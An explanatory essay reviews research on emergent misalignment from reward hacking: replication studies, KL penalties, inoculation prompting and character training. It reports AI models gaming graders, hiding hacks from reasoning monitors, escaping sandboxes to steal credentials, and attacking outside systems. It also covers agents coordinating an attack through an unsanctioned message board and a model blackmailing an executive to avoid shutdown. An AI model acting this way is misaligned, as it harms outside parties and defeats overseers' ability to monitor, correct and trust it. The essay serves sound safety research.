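A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined *emergent misalignment*, which is misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow kind of training to unrelated situations. The researchers taught a model about certain reward hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on invented documents that discussed them. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments, taken from Anthropic's production training, where the hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks.

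Nobody outside Anthropic could check this on the same models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the design at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They used DAPO to train the models on programming problems with three built-in hacks. In one setup, they described the hacks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first had the model read roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks and didn't mention the hacks in the prompt.

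The table lists some of the more misaligned Olmo models. The overall score combines several evaluations. The last column shows results from the evaluation that contributed most to that score, in which the model can frame a colleague.

| Model | Source of the hacks | KL coefficient | Overall misalignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Prompt | 0 | 4.0% | 18% |
| 7B | Prompt | 0.02 | 4.3% | 18% |
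| 32B | Prompt | 0 | 6.4% | 27% |
| 7B, first run | Documents | 0 | 12.8% | 65% |
| 7B, second run | Documents | 0 | 10.0% | 39% |
| 32B, first run | Documents | 0 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 32B, second run | Documents | 0 | 5.7% | 15% |

Misalignment did spread, but erratically. Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same environments with the hacks disabled, to see how much of the misalignment came from hacking. The 32-billion-parameter model was clearly more misaligned after learning to hack from documents than after this control training. The evidence for the smaller model was weaker, because its control version had also drifted towards misalignment. Training on the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. The GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from documents alone. When the researchers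 accidentally combined documents and prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to hack but became less misaligned.

A KL penalty did not reliably prevent the hacking. In the experiments with prompts, every model learned to hack with at least two of the three coefficients tried, which ranged from 0 to 0.02. The penalty may also have made the hacking harder to detect. With the highest coefficient, the 32-billion-parameter model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway, which would leave a supervisor who reads the reasoning with less evidence of the hacking. Golechha and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation for this.

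The best-known mitigation is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but Anthropic's study found that the behaviour generalises differently. This is plausibly because a permitted hack is consistent with being a cooperative assistant, whereas a forbidden one fits a character that breaks rules elsewhere too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts a similar result. Training a model to write insecure code made it give immoral advice on other subjects, but this did not happen when the code was for a user's cybersecurity class. The wording also has to come at the right point. Khursheed and colleagues cite a study in which documents describing reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model had learned to hack.

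In a later, harsher test at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. The version before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Yet Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved wherever it had no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research. They warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

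### Rewarding misbehaviour in a model with a trained character

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a firmly trained good character would stop rewards from spreading bad behaviour in gpt-oss-20b. They wrote a *constitution*, a document that set out the model's character in five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. The last two served as markers, since the model had neither preference beforehand and the researchers could easily see whether it kept them. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on answers that followed them, and finally by reinforcement learning with another model as judge. After this training, they rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

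In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in mathematical form, up from 8%. The models with a trained character reached 60% by then, but caught up after 120 steps. When the researchers kept rewarding these models for following their constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate was limited to 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned the behaviour about as slowly, so that rule didn't cause the delay.

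Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a trained character reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers. Such reasoning makes the misbehaviour easier to spot for anyone who reads it.

In the other experiment, the models trained in coding environments where they could cheat. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a trained character learned to cheat too. Mixing in questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of the training, did not reduce the cheating. On a second set of tasks, the character made hacks less visible, although it made another kind of misbehaviour more visible. Monitoring models caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of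 the original model's, apparently because the hacks occurred on tasks where they were harder to detect.

More of the character survived in behaviour other than what earned the reward. After training that rewarded cheating, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks unlike the coding environments. Training on disguised requests made the original model lie more on a test of honesty but barely affected the character-trained models. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, while the preference for America often faded. The damage also spread a little, since all the models took harmful actions more often in simulated workplace dilemmas after learning to answer the disguised requests. Rates of the more extreme kind of emergent misalignment stayed near zero.

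These results come from one fairly small model, with a single run of character training for each version of the constitution. The rewards were also artificial, since half of each training batch contained the mathematical disguise and every coding environment was open to cheating. The results are good evidence that a trained character doesn't withstand a reward that directly opposes it, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much accidental reward for cheating would overcome that character.

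### How often it arises without planting

According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese trade-press report, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month in 2026 to review them. It found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of them. Opportunities to learn cheating are evidently common in real training, though not usually as concentrated as in Hacker-Opus's training.

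Serious misbehaviour is much harder to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is a rate of one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anything real. Three of the four cases came from about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. Neither rate measures how a model would behave in a new kind of situation. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

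In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes OpenAI's report, which calls the attack the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

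The incident provides almost no evidence about restricted sampling, because nobody compared agents held close to a trusted base policy with agents that weren't. It also isn't a clear example of untrained behaviour, because agents had already begun leaving each other notes during training runs in May, as Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

### Dormant habits and good dispositions

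Behaviour that training never reached does no harm if nothing triggers it. Astral Codex Ten finds the Hacker-Opus results potentially reassuring for this reason. The model refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. If reward hacking teaches misconduct only on graded tasks, most users will never see that misconduct.

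The essay also describes an argument by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who distinguishes reflexes from plans. On this argument, a reflex, such as a habit of writing like clickbait, carries over from training to ordinary use because the model doesn't think before doing it, while an elaborate plan to hack a benchmark doesn't, because it achieves nothing elsewhere. Nostalgebraist regularly used two models with a reputation for cheating on benchmarks and had never seen either try anything similar.

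But one person's experience can't rule out a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks. The distinction between graded tasks and other tasks is also less reassuring for a coding assistant than for a chatbot, because programmers constantly ask coding assistants to make a set of tests pass. And if the theory of Bayesian imitators is a guide, simple events will keep happening for the first time, so a dormant habit may still appear.

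The more hopeful argument is that if a narrow set of bad examples can make a model bad in general, a modest number of good examples might make it good in situations that nobody thought to include in training. The most concrete case comes from Anthropic, whose researchers in 2025 put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email and let it discover that an executive planned to shut it down. The model resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from across the industry sometimes did the same.

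Anthropic traced the blackmail to the model's original training on internet text, which includes many stories of hostile AI, as Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?*. Safety training at the time consisted mostly of chat, and it made the blackmail neither better nor worse. The behaviour survived because safety training hadn't covered situations in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic found that showing the model good behaviour was not enough, and that teaching it why the bad behaviour was wrong worked better. It says newer models no longer blackmail anyone.

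This is real progress, and it would be hard to explain if training affected only the situations it sampled. But the company was testing for a failure it already knew about, and its audits missed the misconduct that led to the cybersecurity incidents. Khursheed and colleagues also found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference once rewards worked against the rules. Their model was far smaller than Claude, and one version of their constitution justified avoiding harm by America's interest in leading the AI industry, which has little bearing on why a model should refuse to help a criminal. Better reasons might make more difference, but nobody has yet shown that they do when training rewards the opposite behaviour.
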